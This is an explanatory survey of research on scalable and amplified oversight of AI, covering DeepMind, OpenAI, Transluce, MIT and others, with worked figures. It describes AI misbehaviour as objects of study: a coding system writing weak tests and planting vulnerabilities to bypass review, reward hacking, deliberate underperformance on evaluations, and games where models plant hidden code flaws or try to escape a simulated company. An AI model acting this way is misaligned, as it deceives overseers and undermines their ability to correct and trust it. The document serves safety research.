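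Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted a single research direction, but found that one kind of test doesn't suit both approaches equally. If models aren't scheming (trying to undermine their overseers), a sandwiching experiment can compare the two approaches directly. For models that might be scheming, they suggested having one team sabotage copies of the model and a second team show that its method still works on those copies. This may be too strict a test for weak-to-strong techniques that examine a model's internal workings, because the first team could alter those workings in ways that a real scheming model could not. They saw no clear way to become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on a scheming model, though they didn't think this ruled the techniques out.

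## Google DeepMind's term: amplified oversight

In their 2025 paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety, Shah and colleagues on the company's safety team call their goal amplified oversight. They want a person's feedback on an output of a superhuman system to be as good as it would be if that person understood all the system's reasons for producing it and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". This defines the goal by the quality of the overseer's judgment, so a method that only makes better use of poor labels doesn't meet it.

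No real judge has to meet those two conditions. A debate judge, who follows a single line of argument, could satisfy the definition by reaching a verdict as good as the ideal judge's.

Unlimited reflection would make up for the free week the code reviewer doesn't have. Understanding the system's reasons would help a reviewer who has never used the encryption library, as long as the system had accurate information about how the library behaves. But neither condition helps a reviewer with 300 changes waiting, because the definition concerns one output at a time.

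### Informed oversight, and what one output leaves out

The definition comes from a more ambitious principle called informed oversight, which depends on how Shah and colleagues define misalignment. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, with no information about where the user is, the reason for the harm lies outside the system, so Shah and colleagues class it as a mistake rather than misalignment.

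The principle then follows in four steps:

1. Behind every misaligned output is an intrinsic reason that the designers would reject.
2. An overseer who knew everything the system knew would know that reason.
3. If the overseer also never endorsed an output wrongly, they would reject this one.
4. A system is therefore not misaligned if such an overseer would endorse all its outputs.

"Knew" has a very broad meaning here that includes habits training has built into the system, even if the system can't describe them, much as a person can have unconscious biases. Informed oversight still doesn't prevent every harm. If a system designs a new chemical compound with destructive properties that it did not foresee, an overseer who knew everything the system knew would not foresee them either.

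Amplified oversight keeps the well-informed overseer but requires good feedback on only one input and output. It therefore drops the fourth step, which requires a verdict on every output. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, had already warned that even perfect amplified oversight might not ensure alignment, because a system could behave differently in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

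The definition also replaces an overseer who always endorses outputs correctly with one who can reflect without limit. The two overseers are equivalent only if enough reflection always leads a person to the right answer.

### A contract of several thousand pages

Shah and colleagues illustrate the idea with an AI system that writes long legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted, so labelling a single contract for training would be too expensive.

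Developers could instead train a second system to find flaws. Suppose the client wants the right to leave the contract after one year. Page 40 grants that right, but a definition on page 2,100 restarts the year whenever the client places a new order. The second system quotes both passages. The client can then compare them with what they wanted, decide that this is a flaw, and give the contract a low rating without reading the rest.

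This works because an AI system does the difficult part, finding the two passages. The client is in a weaker position when the second system reports nothing, because they can't tell whether the contract is sound or the system missed or withheld a flaw.

Shah and colleagues distinguish amplified oversight from asking an AI system to explain its work, since the system might give a convincing explanation in bad faith. Amplified oversight requires a training procedure that gives good reason to believe it correctly extends human judgment to cases people can't understand directly. The team favours debate because an opposing system can win by exposing what the first one left out.

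### Why the team changed the name

The team used the term "scalable oversight" until the summer of 2024. In a July talk titled *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described an AI assistant that helps people check facts as an approach to scalable oversight. In the team's August summary of its work, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan listed "scalable oversight" among the subteams but put the research under the heading "Amplified Oversight".

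They explained that they chose the term because this work, which others often call scalable oversight, doesn't necessarily include "scaling to large numbers of situations, as in monitoring". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, repeat the explanation in a footnote.

The meaning the DeepMind team wanted to avoid is close to the original meaning of "scalable oversight." The shortage of evaluations described in the 2016 paper is a separate problem from amplified oversight.

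The 2025 paper discusses this separate problem in a later section on training and monitoring, where it calls part of the solution "efficient and scalable oversight." Shah and colleagues expect amplified oversight to take too many resources to use on every action, even if it can settle whether one action is acceptable. They propose using AI judges that need fewer resources for most cases. Such a judge can pass a difficult case to one that uses more resources, whereas amplified oversight has to produce a reliable verdict itself. "Scalable" here means that oversight can cover more cases, while in Anthropic's 2022 paper it meant that oversight keeps working on more capable systems.

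The team has not consistently distinguished the two terms. In a December 2024 post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that amplified oversight is "also called" scalable oversight. Jain and colleagues list both terms as keywords for their 2025 paper, despite the footnote. In 2026, Zachary Kenton, who worked on the 2025 safety paper, was still using "scalable oversight" to describe debate.

The description of the goal has also changed, and the latest version is in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

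| Date | Goal of amplified oversight |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Supervision of any single situation, as close as possible to that of a person who completely understands the AI system's reasons |
| December 2024 | Using AI to amplify people's ability to oversee increasingly powerful systems |
| April 2025 | Feedback on one output as good as a person could give with that understanding and unlimited ability to reflect |
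| July 2026 | Weak overseers giving strong AI systems good incentives during training |

The 2025 version sets the most demanding standard. The 2026 version doesn't mention an ideal judge, and its overseer could be a model instead of a person. Shah and Farquhar may not have meant the 2026 version to replace the earlier definition, since it comes from a short progress report and they still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of their overall vision.

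### Goals, weak labels and people's values

Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, and amplified oversight addresses only the first. Specification gaming, which includes reward hacking, comes from a flaw in the training signal. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations.

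One of their scenarios involves both. Developers reward a coding system according to how many of its changes they deploy. It learns to write weak tests that its code easily passes, because the reviewers rarely notice. A critic that pointed out the weak tests would make the reward more accurate. But even if every verdict were correct, writing good code and getting changes deployed could earn the same rewards during training, and the system might have learned to pursue deployment. Later, with more permissions and less supervision, it could add a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. To address this, Shah and colleagues propose training the system on a wider range of situations, including ones chosen to make it fail.

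Shah and colleagues discuss weak-to-strong generalization in their chapter on amplified oversight, under the heading "Sidestepping improving human oversight", although the method doesn't fit the chapter's definition of that term. They prefer debate because they are more hopeful about improving oversight than about understanding generalization well enough to rely on it.

The 2026 wording makes this boundary less clear. Shah and Farquhar include a training method called MONA in their account of amplified oversight, but describe it as an alternative to amplifying the overseer. MONA rewards each of an agent's steps according to whether the overseer expects it to be useful, not according to what the agent later gains from it. A coding agent would earn nothing for planting a vulnerability to exploit next week, even if the overseer failed to spot it. MONA improves the agent's incentives, which fits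 the 2026 wording, but it doesn't improve the overseer's judgment, which the 2025 definition requires.

The 2025 paper says that people should generally stay involved in training, evaluation and monitoring, so that systems continue to respect people's values. As trust in AI grows, developers might delegate some judgments to it or train models to imitate them. Shah and colleagues leave open what form human involvement should take. A protocol could therefore count as amplified oversight even if people judged only a small share of the outputs, but a fully automated one would be hard to reconcile with their account.

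Bridgers and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary partly because they are right about their own preferences by definition. A commenter on their post objected that people answer the same question differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers when asked about them. The commenter also expected AI systems to become good at predicting what people will want in new situations. The 2025 definition avoids part of this objection because it refers to what a person would decide after unlimited reflection. Under this definition, however, a rater's actual answer can be wrong, even about values.

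### Testing against a judge nobody can consult

Researchers can't consult the ideal judge, so they need a substitute. In some debate experiments, the debaters have read a whole story and the judge sees only short quotations from it. A second judge who has read the whole story can then stand in for the ideal one. This tests the first condition fairly directly, because the hidden text contains the debaters' reasons for their answers.

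Shah, Farquhar and Dragan reported that debate did significantly worse than giving the judge all the information, although theory suggested it should do about as well or better. Because the arguments themselves seemed good, the researchers suspected that the judges, which were language models, were bad at judging debates.

Hiding text doesn't make the judge worse at reasoning, but a superhuman system may reason and persuade better than its supervisors. Other researchers therefore use a weaker language model as the judge. This reproduces more of the gap between supervisor and system, but the weak model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise. The task also has to be hard enough that ordinary human feedback would fail and easy enough for today's models to debate. Shah and colleagues call designing such experiments a core difficulty because nobody knows what the gap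 between people and superhuman systems will look like.

Unlimited reflection is harder to imitate. Experimenters can give people an extra hour or ask an expert, but neither shows where further thought would lead. Some errors may also persist however long people think. For example, raters may favour long answers or answers that agree with their own views. Shah and colleagues suggest avoiding situations where such biases are extreme, or modelling the biases and correcting for them. To correct for them, researchers must already know which of their own judgments raters would reject on reflection.

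It is therefore easier to show that feedback falls short of the standard than that it meets it. If an expert later finds a clause that the client would have rejected, the feedback on that contract was not good enough. But when no expert finds one, the feedback may have been ideal, or the flaw may have been too subtle for everyone involved. Jain and colleagues expect this to get worse, because researchers will find it harder to collect reliable answers to score people against as AI systems approach the level of experts. On moral questions, researchers may already have no good way to collect such answers.

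### Reasons that nobody can put into words

The first condition also assumes that a person could understand the system's reasons. Most methods of amplified oversight rely on AI systems to supply explanations or arguments, but some reasons may have no short explanation in ordinary language. A system might act on statistical patterns in a huge dataset, or on a concept it learned from experience and can't describe.

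Suppose the contract-writing system avoids a certain phrase because, across millions of documents, contracts containing it tended to end in disputes. The pattern depends on hundreds of small details, none of which is persuasive alone. In a debate, the system could offer little argument for its choice, and an opponent with a neat but mistaken argument might win. The client could check how often choices like this had been right in the past, which would be evidence of the system's reliability but wouldn't explain this choice.

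Such reasons still count as intrinsic, because Shah and colleagues include any factor that researchers could train a probe, a small model that reads another model's internal activity, to predict. They write that amplified oversight methods should be able to take these reasons into account, but they don't say how. Research on the inner workings of models might eventually give overseers this information, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues judged it too immature.

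The definition's requirements are also unclear in such cases. If no person could grasp the pattern, a person who understood all the system's reasons would have to think very differently from any real one, and we can't easily say what feedback they would give.

### Combining people and AI raters

Jain and colleagues set a more measurable goal, which they call human-AI complementarity. People and AI systems make different mistakes, so the two together should be able to judge more accurately than either alone. The researchers tested two ways of combining people and AI. In rater assistance, an AI system helps a person reach a verdict. In hybridization, people and AI work separately, and a rule determines whose verdict to use in each case.

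The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Careful human raters had already supplied the reference answers. The AI rater searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the rater's confidence. They also recruited 475 people online who were generally capable but had no special skill in checking facts.

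Hybridization accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of the human raters. The human vote decided 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Human majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
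| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people each to find out which kind of help worked best. One group worked alone and scored 69.3% on the uncertain sentences, while the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The group that saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%. No other kind of help made a significant difference.

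The AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy from about 71% to as much as 86% when the AI was right. But they made people less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With the quotations alone, accuracy rose to 79.3% when the AI was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. A simple form of debate, in which people saw one case for each verdict, barely raised or lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and they suspect that people ignored much of the text because there was so much.

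The gain from showing evidence may be smaller than the table suggests. The final experiment was open to people who had taken part before, so some had practised. In a later round, unassisted individuals averaged 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and combining the AI's verdicts with those of the more practised raters gave 90.3%. In that round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes hybridization look slightly better than it is.

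Researchers can use complementarity to test amplified oversight without an ideal judge. They need reference answers and scores for people, AI and the combination. Complementarity is also a practical reason to keep people involved. Jain and colleagues point out that if AI alone consistently did better than teams that included people, there would be little reason to keep people in most decisions.

But complementarity is a relative goal. A team that is right 60% of the time achieves it if its members each score 55% alone, although the team's feedback would be far from ideal. Hybridization also fits the 2025 definition awkwardly, because the AI made the final judgment on about 85% of the sentences and the method needs no human feedback on them. And Gemini can write a false sentence by mistake, so a rater could do well on this task without learning anything about why Gemini wrote it.

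Rishub Jain led two follow-up studies in 2026 that tested for the effect on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. Hybridization scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions.

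*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to an overseer's work, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Across 3,957 items, a vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the vote was right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. The rules the researchers tried did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

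More worryingly, AI assistance made people less accurate when the AI's answer was wrong or the plan they were judging was unsafe. Where the AI's answer was wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, but only 20.6% after seeing three possible answers from the AI. Unaided people correctly judged 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans. With the two kinds of AI help, they correctly judged 81.2% and 84.9%, although they became better at recognizing safe plans.

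## Judging actions and finished systems as well as training them

Google DeepMind's definition sets a standard for feedback on one output, while Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, is more concerned with how many outputs people have to judge. He defines scalable oversight as the problem of developing techniques to assess whether an action an AI takes or proposes is good, even when the AI is highly capable and knowledgeable. The assessment can be used to train the AI or to decide whether the action would be catastrophic.

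### Better judgment per hour

For Shlegeris, the more central case of scalable oversight is an AI that takes many actions, any one of which people could eventually understand, but they don't have time to do that for each. The aim is to get better oversight for the same human time, or the same oversight for less. Shlegeris also accepts the case people often use to explain the term, in which an AI's actions have properties too subtle for humans to understand. "Understanding" an action here means knowing how good it is. As Shlegeris explains in the comments, the overseer doesn't need to know what the best action would have been.

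In a hypothetical example, an AI system submits 3,000 code changes in a month, and the company has 300 hours of reviewers' time to check them. Sixty of the changes contain a flaw. A reviewer needs five minutes each to find 30 of the flaws, 45 minutes each to find another 20, and eight hours each to find the last ten. An AI critic that points out suspicious passages would cut all these times to a tenth.

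| How reviewers spend the 300 hours | Flaws found without the critic | Flaws found with it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes on each of the 3,000 changes | 30 | 50 |
| 1 hour on each of 300 random changes | 5 on average | 6 on average |
| 10 hours on each of 30 random changes | 0.6 on average | 0.6 on average |

The reviewers can understand all sixty flaws and could find them by spending eight hours on every change, but that would take 24,000 hours. Shlegeris argues that the time available per action limits how subtle a problem people can catch. The critic helps the reviewers catch subtler flaws, so they find 20 more in the same 300 hours. Checking every change for the last ten flaws would still take 48 minutes per change, or eight times the budget.

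Shlegeris allows that the distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions. If judging one action would use up an AI project's whole budget, it makes little difference whether people could do it in principle. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that aren't much smarter than people. If such a system took a dangerous action, the whole project would probably detect it by investigating, but people could easily miss it in the time they can spend on one action. The post includes no experiment to support this forecast about which systems will matter most.

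Like the 2016 paper, Shlegeris treats human time as the scarce resource. Most of the 2016 methods were meant to reduce the number of human verdicts needed, whereas Shlegeris wants to reduce the time each one takes.

### Verdicts that come too late

Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput from latency. Throughput is too low when the budget doesn't buy enough verdicts of the required quality. Latency is too high when the verdicts arrive too late. A second team of reviewers doubles the throughput of an eight-hour review, but each verdict still takes eight hours, and an agent may have to wait that long for permission to act. Late verdicts also make training less effective if developers are updating the system continually, because the verdicts concern an earlier version of it.

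OpenAI ran into the latency problem with its coding agent, Codex. By default, the agent had to stop and ask a person before acting outside a restricted workspace, even to contact a website. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that this often made long background sessions impossible, and that some users approved commands without fully understanding them. In a newer mode, a second agent decides whether to approve such actions. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed approval. The second agent approved 713 of these and refused seven, and the work stopped for a person only three times. The researchers report that, overall, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often in this mode.

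The delays went away because a model took over nearly all of the decisions. People didn't judge any faster, so this saved time in a different way from the code review example, where a person still judged every change.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Someone who screens code before release needs a verdict on all 3,000 changes, but someone training the system can choose how many to label, and might prefer 30 ten-hour reviews to 3,000 six-minute ones. Shlegeris suggested that if larger models learn from fewer examples, developers might do best with far fewer and far more expensive labels than they use today. Which changes they label would then matter a great deal, because in the example above, 30 random changes would include no flawed ones more than half the time.

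A few months after Shlegeris asked for research on this trade-off, Mallen and Belrose published some in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They define scalable oversight as the study of methods for training and evaluating AI systems where cost limits accurate feedback. They present this as a version of the 2016 definition and note that it includes weak-to-strong generalization.

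In their main experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to answer yes-or-no questions by training first on cheap labels from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and then on correct labels. The researchers priced each correct label at $1 and each cheap one at $0.10, in imaginary money, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
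|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Cheap labels helped until the model had learned most of what it could from them. After that, correct labels were better value. With a budget of $257, about half the money went to correct labels, though they made up only a tenth of the total.

Putting two example questions in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on the same $65 budget. On the same $257 budget, buying correct labels for the questions the model was least sure about raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but that gain is no larger than the variation between runs. The second method also delays training, because people have to supply the labels partway through.

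Another test gave some support to Shlegeris's guess about larger models. On exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of the knowledge in a model with 70 billion parameters, but not reliably enough for one with 8 billion. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. They also point out that most of their tasks resemble the models' pretraining data, so a few labels may help more than they would on unfamiliar tasks. And because the researchers chose the prices themselves, the results don't measure how much more accurate a ten-hour review is than a six-minute one. Shlegeris wanted researchers to measure that too, especially for finding hidden vulnerabilities in code.

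### What happens to a 90% catch rate

Suppose tests show that a reviewer catches nine in ten bad code changes. If the system that writes the code isn't trained further, that rate should still hold next month if the work is similar. But if developers use the reviewer's verdicts as the reward, training changes which mistakes the system makes, so the rate may no longer hold.

The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 changes. At first, 90 have flaws the reviewer notices and 10 have flaws the reviewer misses.

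| | Flaws the reviewer notices | Flaws the reviewer misses | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| After training, if only noticeable flaws become rarer | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After training, if missed flaws also become more common | 10 | 40 | 20% |

In the second row, training has helped. There are 80 fewer bad changes, and no more of them get through than before. But the catch rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, because training removed the mistakes that the reviewer was good at catching. Anyone still relying on the old rate would conclude that the ten rejected changes were nearly all the bad ones, when they were only half.

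The third row is worse because four times as many bad changes get through. This could happen if code with a flaw the reviewer misses is easier to write than correct code, since both earn the same reward. Yet the reviewer approves 990 changes instead of 910, so the approval rate makes the system look better than in either earlier row.

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the judge's reward also kept rising as accuracy fell. They suspect that a model trained hard against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They use debate to prevent this during training, but afterwards they keep only the first model's answer. The model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but its users get no help in judging its answers.

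The two stages differ in degree. An agent that revises and resubmits rejected work is also steered towards whatever the reviewer accepts, though without any lasting change to the model. This is partly why OpenAI's automatic approval system stops an agent after repeated refusals.

### A different reviewer for each stage

The two stages also call for different reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that reviews code at OpenAI. In training, the researchers want automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if some are false alarms, and the checks can use extra information about what the task required. A reviewer for finished code has to work out what the programmer intended, and programmers will stop using it if it wastes their time. The researchers say that using one model for both jobs risks failure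 in both.

They want the deployed reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right about a bug that would take five hours to fix later. Checking the comment takes half an hour, and a false alarm damages trust by the equivalent of another hour. The comment is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.1 hours. Even a comment that is certain to be right about a spelling mistake could have a negative value, if reading it takes more time than the mistake would ever waste.

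Checking can take longer than half an hour. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled thinking that one of the reviewer's comments was wrong and finding out only after an hour's work that it was right. This fits Shlegeris's central case, in which people can understand the work but only slowly. In the talk, Trębacz defines scalable oversight as making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. By that definition, a reviewer may stop being good enough as AI's ability to produce code grows.

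The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. For comments on changes written by people, the share is 53%. Programmers therefore seem to find many of the comments useful, but these figures don't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed.

### Oversight of systems already in use

Some researchers have extended the term from individual actions to whole systems. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, says that oversight has traditionally meant asking whether training makes a model match human judgments or do its tasks accurately. Schwettmann, who works at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, asks what it would take to oversee a complete system as people use it, and proposes continually measuring how close the system is to failing.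 One Transluce tool turns a vague description of a behaviour, such as flattery, into detailed criteria. Specialised AI agents then search for situations that produce the behaviour, and researchers try to estimate how often those situations occur in real use. Schwettmann adds that developers could use the findings to improve the reward used in training.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out a plan for an overseer, a model that answers questions about another model. One such question is whether the other model deliberately underperforms when it is being evaluated. A short program can test this by giving that model the same kind of task with and without a line announcing a safety evaluation. A third model scores the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average drops by more than 1.5 points when the line is present. Transluce proposes to train the overseer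 on the results of about 100,000 such programs, each with about 10,000 different inputs. Anyone could check the overseer's answer by running the program again. But the result would answer the original question only if a drop of more than 1.5 points, as scored by another model, is a good measure of deliberate underperformance.

An overseer can also restrict a system without retraining it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, define scalable oversight as developing methods that let weaker but trustworthy people or models supervise and constrain stronger systems. Their own method works while the system is in use:

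1. The agent lists some possible actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers score every option. The penalty for an option is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default.
3. The agent takes the option with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty. A larger λ makes it more cautious.
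4. The method then adjusts λ according to whether the action did harm: new λ = λ + η × (loss − α). The loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the rate of harm that people have agreed to tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful action, so λ stays level when one action in twenty does harm. If harm occurs more often, λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious.

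Overman and Bayati prove that the share of harmful actions among the first n can't exceed α by more than a fixed number divided by n. If λ starts at 0 and the agent always chooses the default when λ is at least 3, the fixed number is 3/0.3 + 1 = 11, so the excess is at most 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 1.1 points after 1,000. The result holds whatever situations the agent meets, provided the default is harmless and the overseers' scores distinguish every other option from it. In one test, an agent played a text-based game with a 10% target for avoidable ethical violations. The actual rate was 10.9%, and the agent earned an average reward of 49, compared with 54 without oversight and 35 when it always took the default.

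Someone must find out after each action whether it did harm. Late answers are a minor problem, since a delay of up to D actions adds at most D/n to the limit. A reviewer who consistently misses one kind of harm is a bigger problem, because the method adjusts only to the harms the reviewer reports. The guarantee also applies to a long-run average. Tolerating one bad action in twenty may be reasonable for untidy code but not for irreversible actions, and Overman and Bayati say the guarantee is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

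These definitions leave open whether people have to be involved. In December 2025, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, described scalable oversight as an approach to AI control "in which AIs supervise each other". AI control usually means safety measures that should hold even if a system is trying to subvert them. According to a footnote, people used to count scalable oversight among alignment techniques, but it usually works through incentives. By April 2026, a revised version of the entry instead called it the problem of providing reliable supervision of AI outputs, even as AIs become smarter than humans. In both versions, the techniques aim to make outputs easier for humans to evaluate or to provide a reliable training signal.

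### Are leading labs already doing it?

If AI-assisted code review counts as scalable oversight, there is good evidence against Bodkin and colleagues' October 2026 claim that nobody had documented a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Trębacz and colleagues had reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's model reviewed every proposed change to the company's internal code, and more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. Trębacz's talk presents this work as scalable oversight in practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a similar tool that reviews proposed changes before they enter the company's code. Anthropic estimates that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website.

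The claim is easier to defend if "protocols" means debate or iterated amplification, since neither company describes its reviewer as using them. But OpenAI's reviewer grew out of the critic that McAleese and colleagues called a scalable oversight method in 2024. Bodkin and colleagues mention automatic reviews among Anthropic's safeguards. They object that review by AI can't replace human understanding until someone shows that such review is adequate.

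Bodkin and colleagues could not find research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of output, but Shlegeris had described almost exactly that problem two years earlier. Google DeepMind tested one response to it in fact-checking experiments, sending people only the sentences on which the AI was unsure. Such methods ration human attention but don't ensure that anyone understands the rest of the work, which is what Bodkin and colleagues want.

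Their evidence that understanding is declining comes from public code published by 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, although cleaner code or automatic reviewers that comment first could also reduce human comments.

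Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and spend up to about ninety minutes questioning the people responsible for it. The people questioned may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. If they can't explain an important part, the lab has to pause work on it, and the release of anything that depends on it, until they can.

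The auditors would check only a sample. If people fail to understand a share f of the work, the chance that n random audits reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 99% chance, 17 audits are enough when f is 25%, and 90 are needed when f is 5%. The number of audits needed doesn't grow with the amount of code the AI produces. But the audits are designed to detect a general loss of understanding, and most individual flaws would fall outside the sample. Bodkin and colleagues say the idea has yet to be tested in the real world. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours from the lab's staff.

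## Two proposals for what would count as success

A comprehension audit has a clear pass mark, because the people questioned can either explain the work or they can't. But most definitions of scalable oversight leave open how to tell whether the problem has been solved. In April and May 2025, two teams gave different answers. A team at MIT treated success as a probability and estimated it by having AI models play games against each other. A team from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, treated accurate oversight as one premise in an argument that a particular system is safe for a particular job.

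### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, define scalable oversight as any process in which weaker AI systems monitor stronger ones. The definition mentions neither people nor training. They studied only protocols that need no training, which excludes weak-to-strong generalization, though they note that researchers could score it the same way. They don't use the term entirely consistently, since the introduction lists scalable oversight alongside iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, but an appendix counts both as scalable oversight protocols.

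They wanted a number because regulators of other dangerous technologies use numbers. The US standard for nuclear reactors, for example, is less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

Each of their experiments is a game between an overseer and a system, usually a more capable one, that tries to defeat the oversight. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the system's is S, the overseer's chance of winning is:

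p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. One rated 400 points lower wins with probability 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and each model has two, one as overseer and one as opponent. For general ability, the team used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead in general ability can produce a larger or smaller lead in a game. If the two sides would be evenly matched at equal general ability, and the system gains half a point of game skill for each extra point of general ability, a 400-point lead in general ability gives it a 200-point lead in the game. The overseer then wins 24% of the time.

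| Game | The overseer succeeds if | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | a judge picks the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | a group finds the one player secretly working against it | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | no working hidden flaw gets past the review | System | 10.0% |
| Wargames | an AI in a simulated company fails to escape | Overseer | 9.4% |

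Success generally falls as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The rate is much higher than in the other games, but random play almost never wins those.

The four estimates for a 400-point gap also come from extending fitted lines beyond what the team tested. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer faced an opponent more than 274 points above it. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, the games ended in April 2025, and the models schemed only because they were instructed to.

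The result for code is less alarming than it looks in the table. More capable systems won more often because they were better at producing hidden flaws that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of less capable systems.

### A chain of overseers

A large capability gap might be easier to cross in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

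Suppose a target system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. If the game favours neither side at equal ability, the overseer beats the target directly about 1% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 400-point steps slightly lowers the chance of success, because winning both has a probability of (1/11)², or 0.8%. If the game instead gives the overseer an 800-point advantage at equal ability, the overseer wins the direct contest half the time. With two steps, the overseer is 400 points ahead in each, and the chance of winning both is (10/11)², or 83%. With four steps, the chance of winning all of them is 88%.

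So a chain helps when the game favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the game favours neither side and both roles gain equally from general ability. The success rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

They also consider what happens if such a test is repeated. If each test carries a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half after about 6.6 tests. With a 1% risk, this takes about 69 tests.

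The multiplication treats the steps as independent, and the team tested only single steps. A chain also needs a way to make each system trustworthy before it takes over as overseer, which the games don't include. An overseer that spots a hidden flaw stops one attack, but the system that planted the flaw is still hardly fit to oversee the next system.

### How much the truth pays

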